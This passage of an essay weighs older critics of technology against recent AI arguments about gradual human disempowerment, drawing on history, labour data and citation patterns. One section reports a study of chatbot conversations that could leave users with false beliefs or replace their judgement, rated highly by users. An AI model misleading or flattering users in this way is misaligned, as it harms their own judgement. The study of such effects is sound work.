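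But competition hasn't pushed every region towards the same kind of state. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* argues that competition produces larger, more centralised states where states are close together, and larger but less centralised empires where they are spread out. It also questions Charles Tilly's explanation of how war built strong states, because rulers have a reason to collect as much revenue as they can whether or not they face a foreign threat. Tilly could still be right that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens, since a ruler who wants revenue for any purpose needs people to produce it. But war would then explain less of that responsiveness.

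### Muskets in New Zealand and warships in Japan

Some of the best cases for Dafoe's theory come from societies that suddenly encountered a new weapon. In the early nineteenth century, the Ngāpuhi people of northern New Zealand acquired muskets from European traders before most other Māori. Their leader Hongi Hika brought back several hundred muskets in 1821 and led devastating raids on tribes that had few or none.

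The other tribes then had little choice but to get guns of their own, and they put enormous effort into preparing flax and growing potatoes to trade for them. By the late 1830s most tribes had muskets, nobody had much of an advantage, and the fighting had largely died down. Perhaps 20,000 people had been killed. The historian James Belich has suggested that potatoes mattered as much as muskets, because they fed the long expeditions. That complicates the story but hardly weakens the theory, since the potato was also a new technology that tribes without it had reason to adopt.

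In Japan, competition changed institutions as well as weapons. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open its ports. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū were among the most hostile to foreigners. But after Western ships bombarded both in 1863 and 1864, they bought Western arms and led the overthrow of the old government in 1868.

The new Meiji government abolished the domains in 1871, made schooling compulsory in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. In 1876 it banned most samurai from wearing swords in public. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, an army of mostly conscripts defeated them. Many of the men who had fought to keep foreign ways out of Japan later adopted them, and so helped to destroy their own class.

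China faced the same kind of pressure but responded less thoroughly, and lost a war to Japan in 1895. The theory can explain why the less thorough response harmed China, but not why Japan's leaders changed course so much faster, which depended on politics inside the two countries.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan's earlier history is the most famous apparent counterexample. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in huge numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the Tokugawa rulers, who governed from 1603, deliberately returned to the sword. If he was right, an advanced society gave up a decisive weapon for more than two centuries.

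Historians have since cast doubt on much of this. The Tokugawa government restricted gun-making, but domains kept guns in their armouries. David Howell has shown that villagers also kept large numbers of them, mainly to drive wild animals from their crops. Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them and stopped fighting with them.

What remains of the story fits Dafoe's theory quite well. The Tokugawa had defeated their domestic rivals by 1615, and no foreign power seriously threatened them for most of the next two centuries. They therefore had little reason to pay for better guns and some reason to keep weapons away from potential rebels. When a serious threat appeared in 1853, the restraint ended within about fifteen years. This is discouraging for hopes that a single country could show similar restraint with AI, because few countries now are as protected by the sea or as free from foreign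 threats as Japan was.

### Weapons that most countries don't build

Modern agreements are harder for Dafoe's theory to explain. Armies used poison gas extensively in the First World War, but the main European armies did not use it on the battlefield in the Second, although they had large stocks. By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. The theory can explain part of this. Gas was not very effective against soldiers with masks, and each side could retaliate, so armies lost little by giving it up.

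That explanation doesn't work for nuclear weapons, which are extremely effective. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. More than sixty years later only nine do, although Germany, Japan, South Korea and many others could afford them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Germany and Japan can do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States has promised to defend them, which shields them from some of the competition. Inspections and the threat of sanctions have also discouraged countries from building bombs. These explanations suggest that countries could show similar restraint with other very powerful technologies if somebody protected them from the consequences and somebody else checked that their neighbours were refusing too.

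The nuclear case is only a partial success, because the nine countries that have the weapons include the strongest military powers. If a treaty stopped most countries from developing very advanced AI, but not the United States and China, the competition Dafoe describes would continue between the two countries where it matters most.

### Which societies count as evidence?

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has collected cases of societies that took unexpected technological paths. One is Cahokia, near present-day St. Louis, which became a complex and powerful hierarchical society without writing. In *No True Scotland* (2026), part of a series on these cases, Maas asks whether a determinist may fairly ignore them because they are premodern.

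Farming states tended to defeat or absorb their less advanced neighbours, which would be one reason to ignore those societies, but the states did not always win. The Sea Peoples helped bring down wealthy states at the end of the Bronze Age without the same range of technology, and many peoples without a central bureaucracy prospered beside empires or outlasted them. Maas warns that arguments from competition can easily suffer from survivorship bias, because any method the winners used will seem to be the reason they won.

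The records are biased too. In the second century, the Kushan, who ruled parts of Central and South Asia, built wooden towers more than 400 feet tall. Lightning eventually burned them down, so they left much less trace than Rome's stone buildings. Maas also mentions Silbury Hill in England, a huge mound built by subsistence farmers at about the same time as the pyramids at Giza. It counts against Mumford's view that projects on that scale needed a king and a bureaucracy.

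A stronger reason for setting premodern cases aside comes from the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought capitalism acts like an "economic force field" on technology. On this view, a merchant in ancient Rome could ignore a better method for decades, while a nineteenth-century American manufacturer who did so would go bankrupt. Maas replies that premodern societies were not static. Their slower change might even make it easier to isolate the effects of one invention before the next arrives. Historians also disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so it is hard to say which earlier technologies contributed to it.

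Maas is right that researchers should include these cases, but most of them don't refute Dafoe's theory, because it allows for variety where competition is weak. A defender could, though, explain away any surprising case by saying that competition was weak there. Drago made a similar complaint about Mechanize's claim that some technologies are unstoppable. A proper test would first measure the threat each society faced, for instance by counting its wars and hostile neighbours, and only then look at what technology it used.

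### What competition doesn't explain

Selection can only act on things that already exist. It may explain why a better gun spread, but not who invented it, when, or why its makers gave it a particular shape. It also explains little about technologies that hardly affect wealth or power, such as musical instruments.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945. Competition between states now works mainly through fear and imitation, which depend on what leaders believe. A government will race if it wrongly believes its rivals are about to build a decisive weapon, but it may not if it trusts an inspector who reports that they aren't. The mechanism is therefore less automatic than the arithmetic suggests, and better information could weaken it.

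A way of life can also spread by means other than wealth and military strength. The Amish, who reject cars and most household electricity, numbered about 5,000 in the United States in 1900. They now number about 400,000 because they have large families and most of their children stay. This growth is possible partly because they live inside a rich country whose army they don't have to join. A larger society that protects people who refuse a technology can evidently sustain their way of life for a very long time.

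A more important limit is that competition by itself doesn't predict disempowerment. States and firms competed fiercely throughout the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and most people in industrial countries became healthier, richer and freer. Dafoe's theory explains why whatever wins will spread, but to predict disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues also need their separate claim that AI will make people unnecessary to winning. If groups of people and AI outperform AI alone, the same competition will protect people.

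The theory also doesn't explain why powerful states sometimes pay heavily for a moral cause. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, while it was still profitable, and then spent decades using its navy and diplomacy to stop other countries' ships. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income each year for sixty years. Britain could afford this because it was so far ahead of its rivals. The campaign also changed the terms of competition for everyone else, since traders who bought slaves now risked losing their ships.

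## What the older critics predicted and what happened

A few of the older critics made predictions with dates. These are a harder test of a theory about competition than past events, which are easy to fit a theory to. A failed prediction may mean that the mechanism behind it was wrong, or only that the date was too early. The difference matters for AI, because a forecast that was sixty years early could still come true.

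### Wiener's factory without employees

In *Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), the mathematician who founded cybernetics told the head of the American car workers' union that a cheap computer connected to sensors and motors would lead to "the factory without employees". Wiener guessed that the situation would become critical in ten to twenty years. If a war took workers into the armed forces, large-scale industrial unemployment might come within two years. He had just refused to advise a company that was thinking of making such controls, and he offered to help the union whether it wanted to build the machines itself or suppress the idea completely.

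Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), also estimated that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established. He predicted unemployment so severe that the depression of the 1930s "will seem a pleasant joke". According to an August 1950 newspaper report reprinted by Afflictor, he warned of a "decade or more of ruin and despair".

He reasoned that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. For example, if a machine can do an hour's work for $2, no employer will pay a person much more than $2 to do it.

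Bailey, in *Were the Luddites right?*, says flatly that the mass unemployment Wiener predicted did not occur. American unemployment averaged 3.5% in 1969, twenty years after his letter, compared with about 25% at the worst of the Depression. The Korean War began in 1950, and by 1953 unemployment had fallen below 3%, although this was a smaller war than the one with Russia that Wiener had in mind.

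Wiener was less gloomy in the revised edition because he had met business managers who seemed aware of the danger. But in his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural". About 5% of American workers were unemployed that year.

Machines can replace many workers without causing mass unemployment. TIME's *Come the Revolution* reports a forecast by someone named Gulick that intelligent machines would replace about 7.5 million workers in ten years. American employment grew from about 59 million to about 66 million during the 1950s, so even if machines did replace that many workers, others must have found jobs.

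*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an assessment for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that Wiener was mistaken because he ignored how economies adjust. It borrows an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a hot dog takes 2 units of labour and a bun takes 1, so 30 units of labour make 10 of each. If automation halves the labour in a hot dog, the same 30 units make 15 of each. Some workers move from making hot dogs to making buns, and everyone still has a job.

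This works only if the machines leave some of the work to people. If they make both the hot dogs and the buns, workers have no other jobs to move to. One reader of the assessment objected on similar grounds that machines had so far devalued mostly human limbs, and that the revolution Wiener described, which would devalue the brain, hadn't happened yet. Another pointed out that the share of American men in the labour force had fallen from 87.5% in 1950 to 70%. The assessment's author replied that more men now study or live long enough to retire, and that more women have jobs.

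Wiener was wrong about the date and about part of the mechanism. He expected mass unemployment from machines that could make only simple, repetitive judgements, but most people who lost that kind of work found other work that machines couldn't do. His failed prediction is much weaker evidence about the effects of machines that can do that other work too.

### Ellul and the year 2000

Ellul ended *The Technological Society* with a chapter on what scientists expected by the year 2000. They imagined routine trips to the moon, completely synthetic food, an end to disease and famine, and knowledge sent directly to the nervous system by electronic signals. Matlack calls such forecasts gross exaggerations, but notes important steps in genetic engineering, artificial reproduction and neuroscience.

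These were other people's forecasts, so their failure doesn't count against Ellul. He mocked the scientists for never asking how society would get from the present to the world they described. He thought the only possible answer was a totalitarian dictatorship, because nothing else could reorganise people's lives so thoroughly.

Most of those inventions never arrived, so this prediction is largely untested. Artificial reproduction did arrive, and it needed no dictatorship. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and more than 10 million have followed, nearly all because their parents wanted a child and chose treatment. Ellul had argued in the same book that people mostly welcome efficient methods, so he could have predicted that they would adopt this one willingly. The case is only weak evidence against his mechanism, because a fertility clinic requires little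 change in the rest of society.

### Hardin and population

Hardin wrote in 1968 that freedom to have children would bring ruin to everyone, but he set no date. He didn't think voluntary restraint could work. As evidence, he said that no prosperous population had kept its growth at zero for any length of time.

That soon stopped being true. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year when Hardin wrote and now grows by less than 1%. Women then had about five children on average and now have a little over two. Japan's population has been shrinking since about 2010. The world's population still more than doubled, from 3.5 billion to over 8 billion, but famines have killed far fewer people since the 1970s than in the decades before.

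China used a great deal of coercion to reduce births, but fertility also fell steeply in Brazil and Thailand, where most couples chose to have smaller families.

This failure counts against the mechanism, at least as Hardin applied it. Hardin thought that parents in a welfare state could shift most of the burden of an extra child onto others, as a herdsman does with an extra animal. But parents in a modern city pay for a bigger home, give up years of their time and get little work out of the child. Many of them would stop at one or two even if they cared nothing about overpopulation. Hardin's reasoning about the pasture still applies to ocean fish and carbon dioxide, because most of the harm from catching the fish or burning the fuel falls on other people.

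Hardin also expected that, over many generations, families who ignored appeals to have fewer children would outnumber those who listened. The rapid growth of the Amish is consistent with this, but half a century is too short to test it.

### Joy's dates

In 2000, Joy thought a breakthrough in self-replicating molecular machines was quite likely within 20 years. He also thought it might be possible to build an intelligent robot by 2030, when computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

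Nobody has built the molecular machines Joy predicted, so his date was clearly wrong. His mechanism may have been wrong too. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that such machines are impossible because of the way atoms stick to each other, but Eric Drexler, who had proposed them, disagreed.

Joy did better on computers, which he expected to be a million times as powerful by 2030. That requires computing power to double about every 18 months for 30 years. A desktop computer in 2000 could do roughly a billion calculations a second, and a powerful graphics card can now do about 100 trillion, which is 100,000 times as many. Home computers will probably fall somewhat short of Joy's figure, but AI companies use many thousands of faster chips together. Robots are still clumsy, but software already does much of the mental work Joy had in mind, four years before his date.

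Joy did not predict a catastrophe by a particular year, so the absence of one so far is little reason to dismiss his warning.

### Does the economy need people less?

The general predictions that resemble gradual disempowerment are harder to check than these forecasts with dates, but they matter more. One is that the economy will need less and less human labour.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the labour share in the United States as remarkably stable at around 60% of GDP. But on a narrower Bureau of Labor Statistics measure that leaves out farms and government, labour's share of output fell from about 63% in 2000 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the bureau's records began in 1947.

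Much of that fall came before 2015, so AI can't have caused most of it. Economists also blame foreign competition, the growth of a few very profitable companies and the way statisticians count the income of the self-employed. At the same average pace, the share would take well over a century to reach zero. About 60% of American adults had jobs in 2025, compared with 56% in 1950, mainly because many more women do paid work.

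The best place to look for an early effect of AI is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

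| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | up about 6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | up about 4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | down about 11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | up about 10% |

For every 100 young workers once in the exposed jobs, there are now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would be if employment in those jobs had kept pace. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to help with their work.

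Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid saying that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

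The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), a study for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs. But fewer people are leaving their jobs too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

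Genre and Parpais report on a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees said they used generative AI, and firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. In June, however, the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect.

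A fall in youth hiring may have causes other than AI. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI was responsible for the decline in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that employers had more general reasons to hire fewer young people. The American study partly accounts for such reasons by comparing young people with each other, but it can't rule out other differences between their occupations.

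None of this shows that the economy has stopped needing people. The most worrying result may be Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that young people lost ground in occupations based on knowledge that can be written down, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on knowledge from practice. Junior accountants get that practice by doing simple work. If firms give that work to AI and stop hiring juniors, they will have fewer experienced accountants in fifteen years and more reason to automate the senior work too. This would be a form of the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, although the firms might see the shortage coming and start training people again.

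### Decisions that people can't check

Winner and Kaczynski both expected people to rely increasingly on systems they couldn't understand. This has happened in many areas. For example, on 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes, largely because of automated trading, and then mostly recovered. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation.

People who don't understand a system can still sometimes hold someone responsible for it. The Dutch tax authority, which used a computer model to pick out suspicious claims, wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many could not find out why. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament took years to expose what had happened, but the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

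Researchers have also begun to measure whether chatbots weaken people's own judgement. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers had an AI model grade about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The model looked for three kinds of severe problem:

- a conversation that could leave someone with false beliefs about reality, in about 1 in 1,300 conversations
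- one that could replace someone's value judgements with the chatbot's, in about 1 in 2,100
- one that could lead someone to act against their own values, in about 1 in 6,000

Milder versions were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. The severe rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 severe cases of the first kind daily. People also tended to rate these conversations more highly than others, so a company that trains a chatbot to please its users could make the problem worse.

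The grades measure only how a conversation could affect someone. The researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterwards, and they had no comparison with people who consulted a friend or a horoscope. The study is good evidence that some people willingly hand over personal decisions, which fits Kaczynski's prediction, but not that society as a whole is losing the ability to make them.

### Prosperity and the vote

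Life got better in many ways while the older critics were warning about technology, and this is the hardest fact for them to explain. Income per person in the United States is more than four times what it was in 1950, after inflation. People also gained political power. Black Americans in the South won effective voting rights in 1965, Swiss women won the national vote in 1971, and dozens of countries became democracies between the 1970s and the 1990s.

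The trend has since reversed. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. But governments still depended on workers, taxpayers and soldiers throughout this decline, so losing that dependence can't have caused it.

A follower of Mumford could say that the prosperity was the "magnificent bribe", and that it worked. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because its defenders can count poverty as oppression and wealth as bribery. To test the theory, a critic would need to say what people would have if the system were not bribing them, and it is hard to think of an answer that doesn't include comfort.

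The spread of voting rights is better evidence, because it is hard to describe as a bribe. A bribe is meant to keep people quiet, but Black Americans won the vote by marching, boycotting buses and going to jail, and then used it to ask for more. Mumford could still reply that nobody votes on the design of a power grid or an office computer system. That is often true, though protesters and voters stopped nuclear power in several countries.

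Kulveit and colleagues can accept the good news more easily, because institutions still needed people throughout. But they also think that prosperity could hide people's loss of influence in future, so a sceptic might reasonably ask whether any amount of prosperity would change their minds.

### What would tell the two arguments apart

The older and recent arguments differ on what would happen once AI can do most paid work. Ellul describes a system that needs people and keeps training them to fit it, and Mumford describes one that keeps them comfortable in return for obedience. On the recent account, institutions would gradually lose their reasons to train people or keep them comfortable.

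Wages are the easiest thing to check, but rising wages today prove nothing either way, because wages rise before they collapse in the model that Kulveit and colleagues use. More useful signs would be a gap that spreads from young workers to experienced ones, falling pay in the jobs AI does best, and displaced workers who can't find jobs that pay as well. Neither of the first two has appeared in the American data so far.

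To make this a fair test, someone who believes the argument should say in advance how much automation it takes. For example, they might predict that typical wages will be falling by the time AI does 90% of the work people were paid for in 2020. If wages were still rising at that point, the economic part of the argument would be wrong, or at least badly incomplete.

Falling wages wouldn't settle the political part of the argument, because people might still live very well on public payments. A sceptic would call this success, and Mumford might call it a larger bribe. The important question is whether people could still change the arrangement, for example by voting for higher payments and getting them, or by closing a data centre its owners wanted to keep.

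Elected governments are usually afraid to cut pensions, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But this is only a partial test, because pensioners have working children, and the officials and police who carry out election results are human. If most adults came to live like pensioners, AI did the work of the officials and police, and governments still gave way to voters, Kulveit and colleagues would be wrong about how much people's protection depends on their labour being needed.

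If payments shrank instead, and strikes and protests no longer made any difference, that would support the recent argument over Mumford's.

By then the result would come too late to help anyone, so it would be better to measure governments' dependence on people while it still exists. Researchers could start with tax records. Personal income and payroll taxes supply more than 80% of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from people's work. If the share of revenue that comes from work falls faster in some countries than in others, researchers could see whether those governments also spend less on schools and health and become less willing to give in to strikers and voters.

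## Why AI risk writers rarely cited the older critics

Anyone who warns that AI will make workers unnecessary has to explain why Wiener's similar warning of 1949 proved wrong. The older critics left many mistakes and insights to learn from, but writers on AI risk have made little use of them. Ellul, Mumford, Winner, Hardin, Olson and Ostrom don't appear in any of four influential texts published between 2002 and 2025.

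| Text | Form | Ellul, Mumford or Winner | Hardin, Olson or Ostrom | Some of the people it does name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Article, 104 references | None | None | Bill Joy, Robin Hanson, Thomas Schelling |
| Alexander, 2014 | Blog essay | None | None | Allen Ginsberg, Nick Land, Nick Bostrom |
| Christiano, 2019 | Forum post | None | None | Nobody |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Article, 70 references | None | None | Allan Dafoe, Marshall McLuhan, Charles Tilly |

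Four texts are too few to show that all AI risk writers ignored the older critics. A reader can also get from gradual disempowerment to Ellul through Dafoe's 2015 article.

AI risk writers do cite old books, so age doesn't explain why they rarely cited the older critics. Bostrom cites Schopenhauer and a 1964 book about freezing the dead. Kulveit and colleagues cite McLuhan's *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), about how printing changed the way people think. McLuhan's book is newer than Ellul's main book but older than Winner's.

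### Missing names and missing ideas

These texts contain Hardin's and Olson's ideas but not their names. Bostrom calls the reduction of existential risk a global public good and wants everyone to share the cost fairly. He also warns that bargaining over what reluctant countries should get for signing could prevent a treaty that would leave every country better off. For this point he cites Schelling's work on strategy and a textbook on welfare economics. He also cites "Burning the Cosmic Commons", a paper by the economist Robin Hanson on colonising space.

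The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for when an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without naming whoever had it first, as engineers use Newton's laws without citing Newton. This probably happened to Olson and Hardin, since by 2002 any student of economics could learn about free riders and overgrazed pastures from an introductory textbook.

The same thing can't have happened to Ellul, Mumford and Winner, because introductory textbooks don't teach self-augmentation or reverse adaptation. A writer on AI who hadn't read their books would have had to come up with these ideas independently.

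### Ellul among the engineers

The older critics weren't obscure. In March 1962 the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* sponsored a week-long conference on technology in Santa Barbara, California, for about two dozen experts. Ellul didn't attend, but he sent a long essay summarising his book, and Matlack describes how the participants argued about it. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of the essay but complained that Ellul made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". Robert Watson-Watt, the Scottish pioneer of radar, joked that Ellul was a pessimist because he had grown up on printed paper, while technologists like himself had grown up on wood shavings and metal filings.

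The novelist Aldous Huxley also attended, as did John Wilkinson, who translated Ellul's book into English after hearing about it from Huxley. Forty years later, Bostrom cited Huxley's *Brave New World* but not Ellul's book. The journal *Technology and Culture* published papers and discussions from the conference later in 1962, so historians and engineers could read Ellul's argument in English two years before the translation appeared.

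Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought the older criticism much closer to AI. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary knew it was a program, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought that such programs might one day treat patients.

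These reactions alarmed Weizenbaum. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give certain decisions to computers, such as a judge's or a therapist's, however capable the computers become. He quoted Mumford on how the clock had changed people's sense of time. He also warned that organisations were relying on programs so large and so often patched that nobody understood them any more, which is very close to Winner's worry about complexity. Weizenbaum commented on the manuscript of Winner's *Autonomous Technology*, which came out the following year.

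AI researchers noticed Weizenbaum's book. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, reviewed it under the title "An Unreasonable Book". In his first sentence he called it moralistic and incoherent, and accused Weizenbaum of using computers to support the views of Mumford, Ellul and Theodore Roszak, a historian who criticised technological society. So in 1976 one of the founders of AI knew of these critics and expected his readers to know of them too, but he thought they were wrong.

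### The paper by Wiener that they did cite

AI risk writers cited Wiener more often. In 1960 he published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science*. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play draughts well enough to beat him, and Wiener concluded that machines could exceed the limitations of their designers and might act too fast for anyone to stop them. He advised people who start such a machine to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

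The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this advice in *Human Compatible* (2019), one of the best-known books on AI safety, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the book. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* also quotes Wiener's warning, from the same 1960 paper, that the catastrophe of machine dominance "comes nearer and nearer". The quotation omits a few words in which Wiener credits Samuel Butler with foreseeing that catastrophe, so a reader wouldn't learn from it that the fear is a century older than the paper.

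I think Wiener's paper lasted mainly because AI researchers could use it in their work. When they give a learning system a numerical target, it sometimes reaches the target in a way they never wanted. Wiener had described this problem, and an engineer can run experiments on it. Ellul was writing about a whole society, and an engineer can't tell from his theory which part of a program to change. Wiener was more useful as long as most AI safety research was about getting one system to do what its makers intended.

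That explanation fits much of the field but not the four texts in the table. Those texts are all about societies losing what they value, so their authors had good reason to be interested in Ellul, Mumford and Winner.

### They had learned from other people

The best-documented reason for the neglect is that the study of AI risk grew out of other traditions. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide existential risk research into three waves. Transhumanists, who hoped people would use technology to live much longer and become far more capable, dominated the first. The second came out of longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to the distant future. Longtermism is closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time.

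The references in the 2002 article fit this description. Bostrom cites *The Transhumanist FAQ*, articles from the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, and eight works written or co-written by Hanson. He presented an early version at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. He also thanks Bill Joy for discussions, so he had at least talked to someone who took Kaczynski's version of Ellul's ideas seriously.

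A transhumanist would also have struggled to accept the older critics' recommendations. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster in itself, so he writes that we shouldn't blame technology for the risks it creates. By this definition, Mumford's plan to cut back the technical system would look like a way of causing an existential disaster.

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop anyone from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. This resembles Ellul's view, but Bostrom's reason was that the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. He recommended "differential technological development", which means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, for example by developing vaccines before new biological weapons. Ellul would probably have doubted that anyone could control the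 order, since he thought nobody could predict where the next invention would come from.

Newcomers to the field mostly learn from the same sources. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical route in. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about the future of AI, then takes a job at a technology company and keeps reading the forums for research on making AI safer. Someone could follow this route for years without hearing of Mumford. The paper also studies career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, which give community members more shared knowledge and more reasons to talk to each other.

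Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased software. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences since 2020. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

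According to Roytburg and Miller, AI ethics draws on critical theory and on science and technology studies, where Winner is still a standard author, while AI safety began with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. So a safety researcher who regularly worked with AI ethics researchers would be more likely to come across Winner.

The study is only indirect evidence about reading, though, because it counted co-authors, and people often cite work by strangers. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they thought citations were a noisier measure. The divide is also less complete than 83.1% suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers used keywords from both fields. The data leave out web forums, where many of the best-known arguments about AI risk first appeared.

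### Writing on forums

Many people who work on AI safety publish on LessWrong, a web forum, before or instead of publishing in journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that speed is one reason, because even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. Another is that universities long regarded the subject as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

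In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding academic venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers on machine learning, and that they were too busy. Transformer also reports that researchers in language processing are frustrated with newcomers to AI safety, who tend to "reinvent" methods that already exist. (Transformer's main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety, so the article isn't an attack from outside.)

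Academic reviewers can refuse to accept an article until its author discusses earlier work, but forum readers can only ask for this. Christiano noted in his 2019 post that none of its concerns were new, but he didn't say who had raised them before. A reader who later reviewed the post liked it but wished it had at least a few links to earlier work.

These habits probably explain why Christiano cited nobody, but they don't explain the other three texts very well. Alexander wrote for a blog and still cited Ginsberg, H. P. Lovecraft and a historian of slavery. Bostrom listed 104 references and thanked several anonymous reviewers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens, a study of how front-line officials use their discretion, and a history of the printing press. They had clearly read well beyond LessWrong by 2025, but they either missed Mumford or decided to leave him out.

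### Working it out again

Writers who can derive an argument from what they already know have less reason to look for earlier versions of it. There is good evidence that this happened with Bostrom in 2002, because he set out his reasoning step by step in an appendix.

He started with machine intelligences and "uploads", which are human minds copied onto computers. Because both could reproduce almost instantly, they could evolve much faster than people. Some of them might spend part of their resources on "hobbies", meaning anything they value that doesn't make them more productive. Those without hobbies would grow faster. If property rights were nearly perfect, the hobbyists would keep what they owned while their share of the total shrank. With weaker property rights, they would eventually die out.

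A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but it would lose to societies that didn't. Bostrom concluded that the only way out might be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

Ellul had made the central point in 1954 with his argument about refusing efficient methods. The two kinds of loss are also very close to what Kulveit and colleagues later called relative and absolute disempowerment. But each step in the appendix comes from evolutionary biology or economics, so Bostrom didn't need a theory of technique to make the argument, whether or not he had read Ellul.

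Alexander took a similar route. He first used the example of the fish farmers to argue against libertarians, then extended the same reasoning to arms races, cancer and machines.

These writers derived their ideas independently, which explains why they didn't start from the older critics but not why they failed to find them afterwards. A search for books about technology escaping human control would have turned up Winner's fairly quickly.

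### Explanations with less behind them

Sociologists of technology turned against theories like Ellul's and Winner's in the 1980s. This shift is well documented, but its effect on AI safety is a guess. Researchers who don't read science and technology studies can't have picked up the field's low opinion of Ellul directly. The effect may have been indirect, if fewer professors assigned his books and so fewer students remembered them. Winner's case is evidence against even an indirect effect, because his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" became one of the most widely read works in the field.

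AI researchers may also have ignored the critics because theories like the one in *The Technological Society* were too vague to test, but this would not explain why Hardin and Olson are missing from the same four texts, since the theory of the commons is precise. These writers also used untestable material. Bostrom cites *Dr. Strangelove*, and Alexander built his essay around a poem, though they used such works as illustrations and may have expected more from a theory.

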